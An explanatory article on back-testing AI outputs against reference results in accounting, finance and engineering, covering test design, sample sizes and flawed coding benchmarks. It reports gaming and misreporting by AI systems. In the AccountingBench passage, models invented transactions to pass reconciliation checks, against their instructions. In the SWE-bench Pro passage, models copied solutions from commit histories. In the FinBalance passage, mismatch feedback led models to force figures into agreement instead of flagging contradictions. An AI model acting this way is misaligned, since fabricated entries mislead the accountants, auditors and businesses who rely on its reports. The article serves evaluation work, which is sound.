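# Back-testing AI outputs in accounting, finance and engineering: how to do it and where it fails

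## What a back-test compares and what a pass implies

A back-test runs a system on past cases with known results and scores how closely its outputs match those results. Traders, bank supervisors and engineers used the method long before language models existed. Firms now apply it to AI systems that keep books, forecast losses or calculate loads.

Suppose an accountancy firm wants an AI system to code its clients' supplier invoices, which means assigning each one to an account in the general ledger, the full record of a business's transactions. Fuel goes to one account, for example, and vehicle repairs to another. The firm gives the system last year's invoices with the codes removed, then compares the system's codes with those in the audited ledger. They match for 96% of the invoices. The firm must now decide whether to let the system code this year's invoices, none of which were in the test.

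*Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (Ceccherini, Lawson and Salhan, 2026) reports a test of this kind on 2,423 real invoices from seven clients of a UK accountancy firm. Professional accountants had coded every invoice by hand, and their codes stood in for the audited ledger. The researchers kept the 12 categories with more than 40 invoices each, which left 2,168 invoices. They used 60% for training, 20% to decide when to stop training, and the remaining 20%, or 434 invoices, for testing. Their best system was SBERT, a small language model with about 22 million parameters, further trained on the firm's invoices. Averaged over five different splits of the data, it agreed with the accountants on 96% of test cases, leaving about 17 disagreements in each test set.

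In this example, the accountant's code is the reference result, the recorded answer or outcome against which a tester compares an output. Conformity is the agreement of outputs with reference results within a stated tolerance. An account code either matches or does not, so the tolerance is zero. For a depreciation charge or a stress in a steel beam, the tester has to state how large a difference still counts as agreement. Conformity can be high because the outputs and reference results are both right or because they contain the same mistake.

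A forward test uses cases whose results are not yet known when the system answers. The firm in the example could run the system on each invoice as it arrives in March, store the codes, and compare them with the accountants' codes at the end of the month. That takes a month, whereas a back-test on a year of old invoices may take an afternoon. The study by Ceccherini and colleagues is a back-test, and its split was based on categories rather than dates, so the training data could contain invoices later than those in the test set.

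Back-testing is fast and, more importantly for AI outputs, does not require the tester to understand how the system works. The tester needs only inputs, outputs and reference results. Few people could trace why a language model with billions of parameters chose one account over another, and reading its answers is a poor substitute because a wrong account code looks exactly like a right one. Cook's *Automation and Validation* describes AI output as plausible by construction but not always correct. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists back-testing as one form of outcomes analysis and recommends comparison with real outcomes even for vendor models whose code a bank cannot inspect, though it leaves generative and agentic AI outside its scope.

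A back-test needs a definite result to compare with. Denning (2025), in *Forecasting*, argues that large language models are hard to validate because conversations, summaries and essays have no precisely defined correct output. This is a fair objection to back-testing a chatbot's conversation, but a much weaker one to back-testing an invoice code or a computed load, where someone can write down the right answer and check for it.

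### Known answers and later outcomes

Reference results come in two kinds, and a mismatch means something different for each.

A back-test can compare an output with a known correct answer. For invoice codes, the answers are in a closed ledger. For engineering problems simple enough to have an exact solution, such as the deflection of a plain beam under a single weight, they can be calculated. Rules or equations determine these answers, so they don't depend on later events. If the output differs from the reference answer by more than the tolerance, either the system or the reference is wrong.

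The other kind is a later outcome, such as a borrower's default, a share's closing price or the load a sensor measures on a bridge. Here a mismatch need not mean that anyone made an error. A lender who put the chance of default at 5% was not wrong merely because the borrower defaulted, and only a large group of such loans can show whether 5% was a good figure. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Market risk terminology*, part of the international rules for banks, uses "backtesting" in this sense, defining it as comparing a bank's daily profits and losses with the value at risk from its model. Value at risk is the worst loss to expect over a given period at a chosen level of confidence. At 99% confidence, losses should still exceed a sound model's value at risk on about one day in a hundred.

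Some accounting entries have a correct answer, such as the code for a fuel bill. Others are estimates, such as the allowance for customers who will not pay, and the later outcome will almost never equal the estimate. Under an earlier edition of the international auditing standard ISA 540, *Auditing Accounting Estimates, Including Fair Value Accounting Estimates, and Related Disclosures*, a difference between the outcome and the amount first recorded does not necessarily represent a misstatement. There is also not always a single right figure when the estimate is made. Under *Auditing Standard 14* of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States, a reasonable estimate made according to the accounting rules is ordinarily not a misstatement, even where the evidence best supports another amount. A tester who scores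 an AI system on whether it reproduces the booked allowance to the pound is therefore measuring how well it imitates one accountant's judgement.

Outcomes are still evidence about the quality of estimates. According to ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, the revised ISA 540 requires auditors to review how previous estimates turned out, to help them judge management's track record. One allowance that proves too low may be bad luck, but six in a row suggest that management tends to underestimate.

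### Verification and validation

A back-test can check whether a system carried out the specified calculation correctly, which engineers call verification, or whether the result matches the world, which they call validation. *What is Verification and Validation?*, a leaflet from the engineering bodies ASME and NAFEMS, formally defines verification as determining that a computational model accurately represents the underlying mathematical model and its solution. It defines validation as determining how accurately the model represents the real world from the perspective of its intended uses.

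Known correct answers support verification. If a simulation program reproduces the exact solution for the plain beam, that is evidence that it solves its equations properly, but not that the equations describe a real beam with rust and loose bolts. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues more generally that a match between a numerical and an exact solution does not establish whether either corresponds to material reality. Cook came across a case while working for Amazon's drone programme. Developers had formally verified some collision-avoidance software, but their mathematical proof assumed that two objects fly at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude. The proof therefore did not show that the software would work for aircraft that turn, change speed or fly at different altitudes.

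Back-testing against a closed ledger is also verification. Agreement is evidence that the system applies the firm's coding rules as the accountants did, but it doesn't establish that the books give a true picture of the business. If the accountants coded a forged invoice for office chairs to office furniture and the system does the same, the match counts as a success.

Validation requires later outcomes or measurements. Comparing an output with them tests the theory, inputs and arithmetic together, so a failure is hard to trace. Oreskes and colleagues note that the modeller then knows something is wrong but may not be able to find out what. A match can also hide faults, because errors sometimes cancel. For example, the deflection of a simple beam depends on the load divided by the material's stiffness, so an engineer who enters both 10% too low will still compute a deflection that matches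 the measured one. But the computed stress will be 10% too low, because the stress in that beam depends on the load and not on the material's stiffness, and stress may determine whether the beam breaks. Verification is therefore still necessary when measured outcomes are available.

The word "validation" is used in different ways. In banking, it covers the whole review of a model, including its design and its monitoring in use, according to *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024). Some earth scientists would rather drop the word. Oreskes and colleagues prefer "confirmation" for agreement with observations, and *Ground-water models* (1993) warns that "validated" suggests to the public that a model is correct, which many modellers would not claim. Anyone who reads that a vendor has validated an AI system should ask which of these things the vendor did.

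### From past agreement to the next case

People run back-tests to infer that a system which agreed with the reference results on past cases will be right on the next ones. This inference is not logically valid, because a correct model would match the record, but a match does not show that the model is correct. Oreskes and colleagues identify inferring correctness from a match as the fallacy of affirming the consequent. In their example, an author promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. A visitor who finds the author at home revising cannot conclude that it is raining, since the author may have stayed in for another reason.

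A mismatch is more informative than a match. If a model does not reproduce the data, there is a fault in the model or in what went into the comparison. Matches only raise the probability that the model is sound, and they raise it more when they are numerous and varied. Two hundred correct codes spread over fifty suppliers are better evidence than two thousand correct codes for the same monthly telephone bill. All empirical evidence falls short of proof in this way, but a firm can still reasonably act on it. How much support a score provides depends on five conditions.

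1. The reference results are right. An audited ledger sounds like a guarantee of this, but under the PCAOB's *Auditing Standards* an auditor obtains reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, that the financial statements are free of material misstatement, and gives an opinion on those statements taken as a whole. A £40 train ticket booked to office supplies can easily survive such an audit. A system that codes the ticket to travel then loses a mark for being right.

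2. The system had no access to the reference results. A language model asked to work out a company's profit for 2023 may have met the published figure in its training data, in which case a correct answer shows recall and not calculation. People can leak the answers as well. ASME and NAFEMS advise against revealing experimental results to modellers before their simulations are complete, because modellers tend to tune a model towards results they have seen. Oreskes and colleagues describe hydrologists who set half their data aside for a final check, found a poor match, and adjusted the model again. At that point the second half had become part of the tuning.

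3. The score was not picked from many trials. Take twenty versions of a system, each of which codes 90% of invoices correctly in the long run, and test each on its own random sample of 100. Chance alone will usually lift the best of them to about 95%. Statisticians call this inflation selection bias. The invoice study gives some reassurance here. Ceccherini and colleagues reported 18 trained configurations for their main form of input, but all six built on SBERT scored between 94.5% and 96.1%, so choosing the best of the six can have added little.

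4. The record contains what determines the result. Two invoices from the same supermarket can be identical while one belongs under purchases and the other under the director's loan account, which tracks money owed between a company and its director. The difference lies in who paid and whether the purchase served the business, and the invoice need not show either. In the same study, SBERT's score on the director's loan category reached 0.53 on F1, a measure that counts both false alarms and missed cases and equals 1 when there are none. It rose to 0.71 after the researchers added a short description of the client's trade. The overall figure of 96% gives no hint of this weak spot.

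5. Future cases resemble past ones. Sudjianto and Zhang point out that even a correct model can do harm in conditions beyond its design. Denning's example is a standard model of computer networks that reliably computes throughput to within 5%. Once engineers install new servers and the workload changes, they have to estimate the model's inputs for the new set-up, and the 5% no longer covers the total error. For some kinds of change theorists can put a bound on the added error, but the old test score does not supply one. With invoices the change may be as ordinary as a new client. A simple lookup table, which gives each supplier its most frequent past code, competed well with the language models while the test invoices came from familiar clients. When Ceccherini and colleagues held one client's invoices out of training altogether, the table did far worse than the language models, because it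 had no entry for suppliers it had never met. SBERT coped better, yet it too needed about 100 of the new client's own invoices, on average, before its F1 score reached 0.9.

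## Setting up the test: references, dates, tolerances and number of cases

Before running a back-test, the tester chooses, in order, the claim to test, the past cases, how to check the reference results, the as-of date and system version, how to split the cases between tuning and testing, the tolerance and pass rule, the number of runs, and what to record. The result depends on these choices, so changing one after seeing the score can turn a fail into a pass without improving the system.

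Public guidance follows much the same order. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, introduces a draft published for comment in January 2026 that goes from objectives to running the test to analysing the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more detail. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. Its advice covers existing tests but not how to build new ones. A firm that back-tests a system on its own records is building a new test, so it has to work out for itself how to choose cases and check references.

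### The claim and the cases

"The system codes invoices accurately" is too vague to test. A testable version would be "The system assigns the wrong account to fewer than 1% of supplier invoices from our existing clients when run once on each." This specifies the task, the population, what counts as an error and the limit. The Network advises evaluators to define what they are measuring and excluding, and to choose a statistic that suits the purpose, such as average accuracy for typical performance or a worst-case figure for risk.

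The cases should resemble those the system will handle in use. The simplest way to ensure this is to draw them at random from the complete list for a period, including the credit notes, bad scans and foreign invoices. If awkward cases are left out, the result applies to fewer kinds of case. The invoice study by Ceccherini and colleagues left out the smallest categories, so its 96% figure does not cover them. If foreign invoices make up 2% of the total, a random sample of 300 will contain only about six. The tester can draw a hundred more foreign invoices, report the error rate for foreign invoices separately, and give it a weight of 2% in the overall figure.

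Some fields have few independent cases to test against. Simonian (2024), in *Investment Model Validation*, contrasts the hundreds of patients in a drug trial with the single history of the S&P 500 share index. Ten years of daily prices contain about 2,500 observations, but they all come from one sequence of events.

### Checking the reference results

Reference results can be wrong even after specialists have reviewed them. Two benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) for AI systems that write software show how common such faults can be. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems from open-source projects. Each problem requires a repair to a program, and the reference is a set of automated tests that check whether the repair works. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 from 1,699 earlier problems. Three software engineers reviewed each of the 1,699, and OpenAI removed those with defects.

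*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found material faults in at least 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the problem did not mention. One required a function named `get_annotation`, so a working repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem did not ask for. For example, one problem came from a software change that fixed three faults. Its description mentioned only one of them, but the tests covered all three.

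The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model often failed them. That is still about 82 faulty problems, or at least 16% of the 500, in a set where three experts had already checked each problem.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks in its public part are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. A separate review by five engineers per task found 249, or 34.1%. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so the estimate misses any faults in the other 445. A forum post, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, reports an independent audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of tasks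 unsolvable. This is weaker evidence, but it does not contradict OpenAI's estimate, which also includes tasks whose tests are too lenient.

A reference that is too strict lowers the score by marking correct outputs as wrong, while one that is too lenient raises it by accepting incomplete work. On SWE-bench Pro, the engineers chose lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review, so even careful reviewers can disagree by a factor of two. The best models had reached 80.3% on this benchmark, but only about 70% of its tasks are sound, so they must have passed some of the broken ones, whether through lenient tests, lucky guesses or answers memorised in training.

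Errors in the reference can also rank a worse system above a better one. Suppose the reference is a ledger in which 3% of the codes are wrong. A system that always chooses the right code will score 97%, while one that has learned to copy the bookkeeper, including the mistakes, will score 100%.

Some reference errors take little effort to find. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend comparing data with trusted outside sources and using automatic rules to flag impossible values. To measure the errors that remain, the tester can have two qualified people review a random sample of cases. Each works out the right answer without seeing the ledger code, the system's output or the other reviewer's answer, and a third person settles disagreements.

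Suppose two reviewers check the same 400 invoices. One finds 12 wrong ledger codes and the other finds 10, with 8 in common, so together they have found 14. The second reviewer caught 8 of the first reviewer's 12, or two thirds. If the second reviewer caught two thirds of all the errors, those 10 imply a total of about 15, or nearly 4% of the sample. The true number is higher if both reviewers tend to overlook the same errors.

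The sample must include cases where the system and the ledger agree, because reviewing only the mismatches can't uncover mistakes that the two share. It can uncover references that were too strict, and correcting those always raises the score. The audit of SWE-bench Verified had a similar limitation. It started from problems that a model had failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong answers.

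### Dates, versions and tools

The system should not receive any information from after the as-of date. To test it on an invoice from 14 March 2025, the tester has to provide the supplier list, the chart of accounts and the client notes as they stood on that day. The current supplier list may contain a default code that a bookkeeper added in June, after correcting the March entry, which would in effect give the system the answer.

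A model can also get later information through its tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (logs of code changes) instead of solving the tasks. The Network recommends turning off internet access unless the task needs it and searching the transcripts for such shortcuts. Neither measure removes answers that a model memorised during training.

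The tester should also freeze the exact model version, prompt, settings and tools. The Network warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. For example, a provider may store the model's parameters at lower precision or limit how much text the model can read at once. A firm should therefore test the service it intends to use.

Most testers adjust the prompt or settings before the final run, and they need separate cases for this. The Network describes tuning on the final test cases as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests two to five cases for first experiments and, as a rule of thumb, 70–80% of the cases for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. A firm may have to reserve a larger share for the final test to support a strict claim.

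A back-test should split the cases by date, with the earlier ones used for tuning and the later ones for testing. Suppose a client starts booking software subscriptions to a new account in October. If the tester splits the year's invoices at random, some November invoices will be among the tuning cases, so the system will be tested on October invoices after being tuned on later examples of the new account. In live use it would have had no such examples. Tuning on January to August and testing on September to December avoids this. The score may be lower, but it is closer to what the firm can expect. If the firm plans to give the system new examples every month, the tester can imitate this by moving the dividing date forward one month at a time.

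### Tolerance and pass rule

A sensible tolerance is the largest difference that would not change what anyone does with the output. *LLM Output Drift* (2025), a study of language models on financial tasks, used a threshold of ±5%. That may be adequate for a revenue figure in a summary, but a bank reconciliation should agree to the penny. A percentage alone is too strict for small amounts, since 5% of a £2 balance is 10p. A rule such as "within 1% or £5, whichever is larger" avoids failing a system for a difference of a few pence.

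Errors within the tolerance can still add up. If a system calculates every depreciation charge 4% too low, each charge passes a ±5% tolerance, but the total for the year is also 4% too low. The tester therefore needs a second limit, on the total or on the average signed difference.

The pass rule sets the number of errors the firm will accept and how to count cases without a usable answer. Suppose a system declines to code 100 of 1,000 invoices and miscodes 18 of the rest. Its error rate is 2% on the invoices it coded, but it coded only 882 of the 1,000 correctly. Either figure may be appropriate, depending on whether staff will handle the declined invoices, but the tester should choose before seeing the results.

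The limit should reflect the damage that errors would do. Sudjianto and Zhang advise banks to identify what could go wrong in the business, translate it into measurable quantities and set a threshold of acceptable risk for each. They also recommend deeper testing for riskier models and an independent review of any tests the developers ran. Preregistration means agreeing on objectives and methods before collecting data. The Network considers this best practice for AI evaluations and recommends that evaluators approve the planned experiments before setting up the model.

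### Repeated runs and the record

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it usually selects each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random this selection is. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had six models carry out the same data analysis with two prompting strategies and four temperatures. They ran each combination ten times, for 480 attempts in all, and found considerable variation even under identical settings.

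Setting the temperature to zero removes this sampling, but the Network notes that outputs can still vary, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. *LLM Output Drift* tested five models with 16 runs per condition. At temperature zero, two small models gave consistent outputs every time, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B reached only 12.5% consistency. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for that figure is 3.5% to 36%. At a slightly higher temperature, database queries stayed stable, but answers based on retrieved documents did not.

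Newer models also reach different conclusions when a test is repeated. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave AI agents the same simulated samples three times and recorded their yes-or-no conclusions. The models Opus, Sol and Terra reached the same conclusion in all three runs on 70–85% of samples. The smaller Qwen3-32B did so on 45% of samples with no real effect and 15% of samples with a weak one. Each percentage is based on only 20 samples.

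Average scores can be much steadier than individual answers. *QuantEval* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, ran three commercial models three times each. The standard deviation of their scores was below 0.5 percentage points for questions and reasoning, and below 2.6 points for the share of trading programs that ran. This is consistent with the other studies, because a system can score 98% in every run and still get a different 2% wrong each time. The average matters to a firm choosing between two systems, while an auditor who needs to reproduce a particular entry will care about the individual answers.

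Repeated runs reduce the random error in a score only up to a point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the model's varying answers. Repeating each question K times divides only the second part by K. In his example, with right-or-wrong answers and question difficulty spread evenly, two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. Ten runs on 300 invoices therefore give a less precise score than one run on 3,000 invoices. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to make scores steadier, since this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions. The test should use the temperature the firm will use.

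Scoring should also match how the firm will use the system. If the firm will run it once per invoice, the tester should average the scores of the separate runs. Counting an invoice as correct when any of five runs was correct would measure accuracy that the firm won't get from a single run.

The Network recommends keeping every input and output, along with the model version, provider, code version, prompts and settings. It also recommends labelling each run as debugging, development or final, and recording the settings that the tester tried and discarded. Without that record, readers cannot tell whether the reported score is the only one obtained or the best of many.

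### How many cases are enough

Suppose the system makes no errors in 300 cases. Its true error rate, p, could still be above zero. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, this gives 0.99%, so a system with an error rate of 1% or more would have less than a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without an error. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is approximately 3/n.

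The formula covers only errors that the test can detect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes this point about drug trials, where a report of no side effects means little unless the researchers looked for them thoroughly. If the references and tolerance reveal only half of a system's errors, 300 cases with no detected errors support an upper bound of about 2% on the error rate, not 1%.

If there are a few errors, the exact binomial method adds up the chances of seeing that many or fewer and finds the value of p at which the sum is 5%. For 300 independent cases, it gives these limits:

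| Errors in 300 cases | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.99% |
| 1 | 0.33% | 1.57% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 2.08% |
| 3 | 1.00% | 2.56% |
| 5 | 1.67% | 3.47% |

So a test of 300 cases can't support a claim of "below 1%" if it finds even one error. The tester can also calculate a two-sided interval, which adds a lower limit. For three errors in 300, the 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 2.9%. For 17 errors in 434, roughly the result in each test set of the invoice study, it runs from 2.3% to 6.2%.

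These calculations assume independent cases, but thirty invoices from one supplier are likely to be all correct or all wrong. *GYROval* (2026) cites a formula from survey statistics, the design effect, which is 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the average number of cases in a group and ρ measures how closely results within a group resemble each other, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 3,000 invoices from 100 suppliers and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 29 = 6.8. The 3,000 invoices then count as about 440 independent ones, and the upper bound on the error rate after a test with no errors rises from 0.1% to about 0.7%. The results of such a test can't be used to estimate ρ, so the tester has to assume a value. The most cautious choice is to count each supplier as one case, which gives a bound of about 3%.

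Miller examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found that the standard error was about three times as large once he allowed for questions sharing a passage. The questions therefore gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. When there are enough errors to analyse, a tester can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole groups of related cases instead of single cases, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does.

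An error count also gives a £40 train ticket the same weight as a £150,000 machine. Suppose a system codes 1,000 invoices worth £2 million in total and miscodes five, including the one for the machine. The error rate is 0.5% by number but at least 7.5% by value. The tester can check every large invoice and sample the rest, or select individual pounds at random and check the invoices they belong to, which makes large invoices more likely to be selected. If 300 randomly selected pounds all belong to correctly coded invoices, the 3/n rule implies that at most about 1% of the money is in miscoded ones. In engineering, the direction of an error may matter more than its size. Underestimating the load on a beam can cause a collapse, whereas overestimating it wastes steel, so the two errors need separate limits.

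Suppose the firm wants to show with 95% confidence that the system miscodes fewer than one invoice in 1,000. If the test allows no errors, the firm needs enough independent invoices, n, that 0.999ⁿ is at most 0.05. Dividing ln(0.05) by ln(0.999) gives 2,994.2, so it needs 2,995 invoices. If the test allows one error, it needs about 4,740, and if it allows two, about 6,290.

Even a good system may fail this test. A system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of coding 2,995 invoices without an error. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the firm would need about 19,450 invoices and a rule that allows up to 12 errors. A design effect of 2 would double both sample sizes. The references also have to be much more accurate than most ledgers. If 3% of the ledger codes are wrong, even a perfect system will disagree with about 90 of the 2,995, and the firm will have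 to investigate every disagreement before it can tell whether the system made any errors.

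## Accounting: replaying closed periods and checking estimates

Accounting suits back-testing better than most professional work because written rules settle most entries and each closed month comes with answers that an accountant has already reviewed. The arithmetic structure of the accounts also lets the tester check more than single answers. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction as a debit to one account and an equal credit to another. For a $200 phone bill paid from the bank, the bookkeeper debits telephone expense and credits cash. Software can then total each account and produce the profit for the period and the balance sheet, which lists what the business owns (assets), what it owes (liabilities) and the difference between them (equity).

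To replay a closed month, the tester loads the opening balances into a copy of the ledger and gives the system the month's documents in the order they arrived. The tester then posts the system's entries and compares the closing balances with the accountant's. The as-of date is the day the accountant closed the month, usually after the month ends. If the accountant closed December on 12 January, a December electricity bill that arrived on 8 January belongs in the test.

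The tester should compare both the entries and the balances, because either comparison alone can mislead. If the system codes a $300 repair as fuel and a $300 fuel bill as repairs, both balances are still correct, so comparing balances misses the errors. A strict comparison of entries can also count harmless differences as errors. For example, one bookkeeper may post three invoices from a supplier as a single entry while another posts three entries, although the balances are the same.

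### Balance sheets rebuilt from a model's own entries

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models with this kind of replay. Its test set has 710 records, each a bundle of documents for a fictional business over a month, a quarter or a year. People wrote the business scenarios, accounting policies and document formats. A program combined these into records and calculated the correct entries and balance sheets. A certified accountant reviewed a smaller set of 143 records from the same program, accepting 136 unchanged and 7 with minor fixes. The reference results are therefore more reliable than those in most real ledgers. The documents are tidier than real ones, since the models received clean text with no handwriting or missing pages.

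In one record, a manufacturer bought raw materials for £37,480.16. This was worth $49,601.24 at the exchange rate on the date of the bill, but the pound rose before the manufacturer paid, and the payment cost $51,422.78. The correct entries record the materials at $49,601.24 and the difference of $1,821.54 as a foreign exchange loss. To produce these entries, a model has to combine an invoice, an exchange-rate notice, a payment advice and a line on a bank statement, while ignoring irrelevant documents in the same bundle.

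In 480 of the records, the documents agree, and the model must write the journal entries, cite the documents that support each one, and report the closing balance sheet. The other 230 records contain a deliberate contradiction, such as an invoice that charges no sales tax based on an expired exemption certificate. For these records, the correct response is to name the type of contradiction and leave the entries and the balance sheet empty.

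Tumpati and colleagues scored the balance sheets of the 480 consistent records in two ways. They compared the model's reported balance sheet with the correct one, to the cent. They also posted the model's entries to their own ledger and compared the resulting balance sheet with the correct one.

| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Replayed balance sheet correct | Entries submitted, as a share of those expected |
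|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 91% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 94% |

For the last four models, the replayed balance sheet was correct 26 to 41 percentage points more often than the reported one. These models often wrote entries that led to the right balances but added the entries up wrongly. Grok's two scores are close because it left out more than half of the expected entries.

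The replayed column is the relevant one for a firm that posts a model's entries to ordinary accounting software, because the software does the adding. Even in that column, the best model got only 55% of balance sheets right. GPT-5 ran at low reasoning effort and the other five models ran with reasoning switched off, so they might do better at other settings. Newer models may also do better. Gemini reported a correct balance sheet for about nine in ten of the simplest records (the paper gives both 88% and 95%) and for almost none of the hardest.

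A balance sheet can also be correct when its entries are wrong. Every expense reduces equity, so coding a repair as fuel leaves the balance sheet unchanged. On the set of 143 records, Gemini cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries where it had the right accounts and amount. When Tumpati and colleagues ignored citations, 57% of entries matched, but only 5% of records had the balance sheet, entries and citations all correct. A more forceful instruction to cite carefully lowered the rate of wrong citations by 1.4 percentage points. Removing every irrelevant document lowered it by 26.4 points, which suggests that the model had trouble telling similar documents apart. Wrong citations waste a firm's time even when the amounts are right, because a reviewer will open an invoice that doesn't support the entry.

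### Feedback that rewards agreement

Tumpati and colleagues then tried to reduce the differences between reported and replayed balance sheets. They replayed each model's entries and told the model about any mismatch, such as reported current assets of $48,500 when its entries implied $51,300. They did not reveal the correct figure. After one chance to revise, Gemini, Qwen and Claude Haiku reported correct balance sheets 30 to 33 percentage points more often.

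The same feedback made the models worse at identifying contradictory documents. The share of contradictions they named correctly fell by 13 percentage points for Gemini, 17 for Qwen and 52 for Claude Haiku. The experiment had only 23 contradictory records, so these falls amount to 3, 4 and 12 records, and Gemini's could be due to chance. After a second round of feedback, Gemini's fall reached 22 points, which was statistically significant.

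If a model missed a contradiction at first, the feedback gave it a list of differences to remove but didn't prompt it to check whether the documents made sense. This is probably why it tried to make the figures agree when it should have stopped. A developer who looked only at the balance-sheet score would have seen a large improvement and adopted the feedback. To notice this failure, the developer needs test cases in which the right answer is to refuse, with a separate score for them.

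A closed ledger contains few such cases, because the accountant resolved the contradictions before closing the month. The tester can recover some from emails in which the accountant queried an invoice with the client or supplier. Otherwise, the tester can plant errors in copies of real documents, as Tumpati and colleagues did with fictional documents. The tester should plant several types of error, because some are much easier to detect than others. The six models identified a bank statement with a wrong closing balance in 98% of attempts, but identified an unsupported claim to recover tax on purchases in only 23%.

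### A year of real books

Each FinBalance record starts from correct opening balances, but in a real business an error in January's closing balances carries into February. AccountingBench, which the New York research group Penrose published in July 2025, required models to close the books of a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, month after month for a year. Penrose compared their balances with those of a certified public accountant (CPA).

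Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes results showing that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month. Later in the year they were more than 15% away, a difference of about half a million dollars. Models put some transactions in the wrong category and recorded others before fully understanding the source data. They then struggled to correct these entries, and further errors built up on top of them.

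The models had nevertheless been passing monthly reconciliation checks, which compare ledger balances with outside records such as bank statements. According to passages from Penrose's own page, quoted in a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces, when the numbers did not add up, models made up the difference with invented or unrelated transactions. The instructions explicitly forbade this. Some commenters replied that human bookkeepers also post balancing entries, known as plugs. But a plug labelled "unexplained difference" at least shows the next reader that something is missing, while an invented customer payment looks like any other payment.

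AccountingBench covered one company and models from mid-2025, so its percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but its design is useful to anyone planning a replay. If the firm intends to let the system run for months without correction, the tester should carry the system's own closing balances forward, as would happen in use. Each month then depends on the one before, so a year is closer to one test case than to twelve. If an accountant will correct the books every month, the tester should start each month from the corrected balances, which also shows which month an error came from.

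### What reconciliation leaves unchecked

A system can record only genuine transactions, pass every reconciliation and still report the wrong profit. Suppose a company buys a machine for $5,000 in cash on 1 January and expects it to be worthless after five years of use. The accountant should record the machine as an asset and charge $1,000 of depreciation to each year's profit, but an AI system books the $5,000 as a repair expense. The company began the year with $20,000 in cash and no debts, and during the year it received $30,000 from sales and paid $18,000 in other costs.

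| At the end of year one | Machine as an asset | Machine as an expense |
|---|---|---|
| Total debits in the trial balance | $51,000 | $50,000 |
| Total credits in the trial balance | $51,000 | $50,000 |
| Cash in the ledger | $27,000 | $27,000 |
| Cash on the bank statement | $27,000 | $27,000 |
| Profit for the year | $11,000 | $7,000 |
| Total assets | $31,000 | $27,000 |
| Equity | $31,000 | $27,000 |

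The trial balance, a list of all the account balances, still balances because debits equal credits in both versions of the entry. Cash agrees with the bank because the $5,000 left the account either way. The balance sheet balances too, since assets and equity are both $4,000 too low. But profit is also $4,000 too low, and in each of the next four years it will be $1,000 too high because the depreciation is missing. These errors cancel over the five years, so even comparing total profit would miss them.

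Comparing the system's entries with the accountant's would reveal the mistake if the accountant got it right. So would comparing the ledger with the company's equipment register. The right answer also depends on company policy. Many companies treat small purchases as expenses to save work, and if this one does so for anything under $10,000, the system was correct. The tester has to include that policy in the system's inputs.

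In *Claude is my accountant now*, Moriarity (2026) describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 to prepare the 2025 accounts of his small software business, which had about $20,000 in revenue. The model took about six minutes. The only check he reports is confirming that the closing cash of $2,728.70 matched the bank and payment accounts. He also prepared the reports for his accountant.

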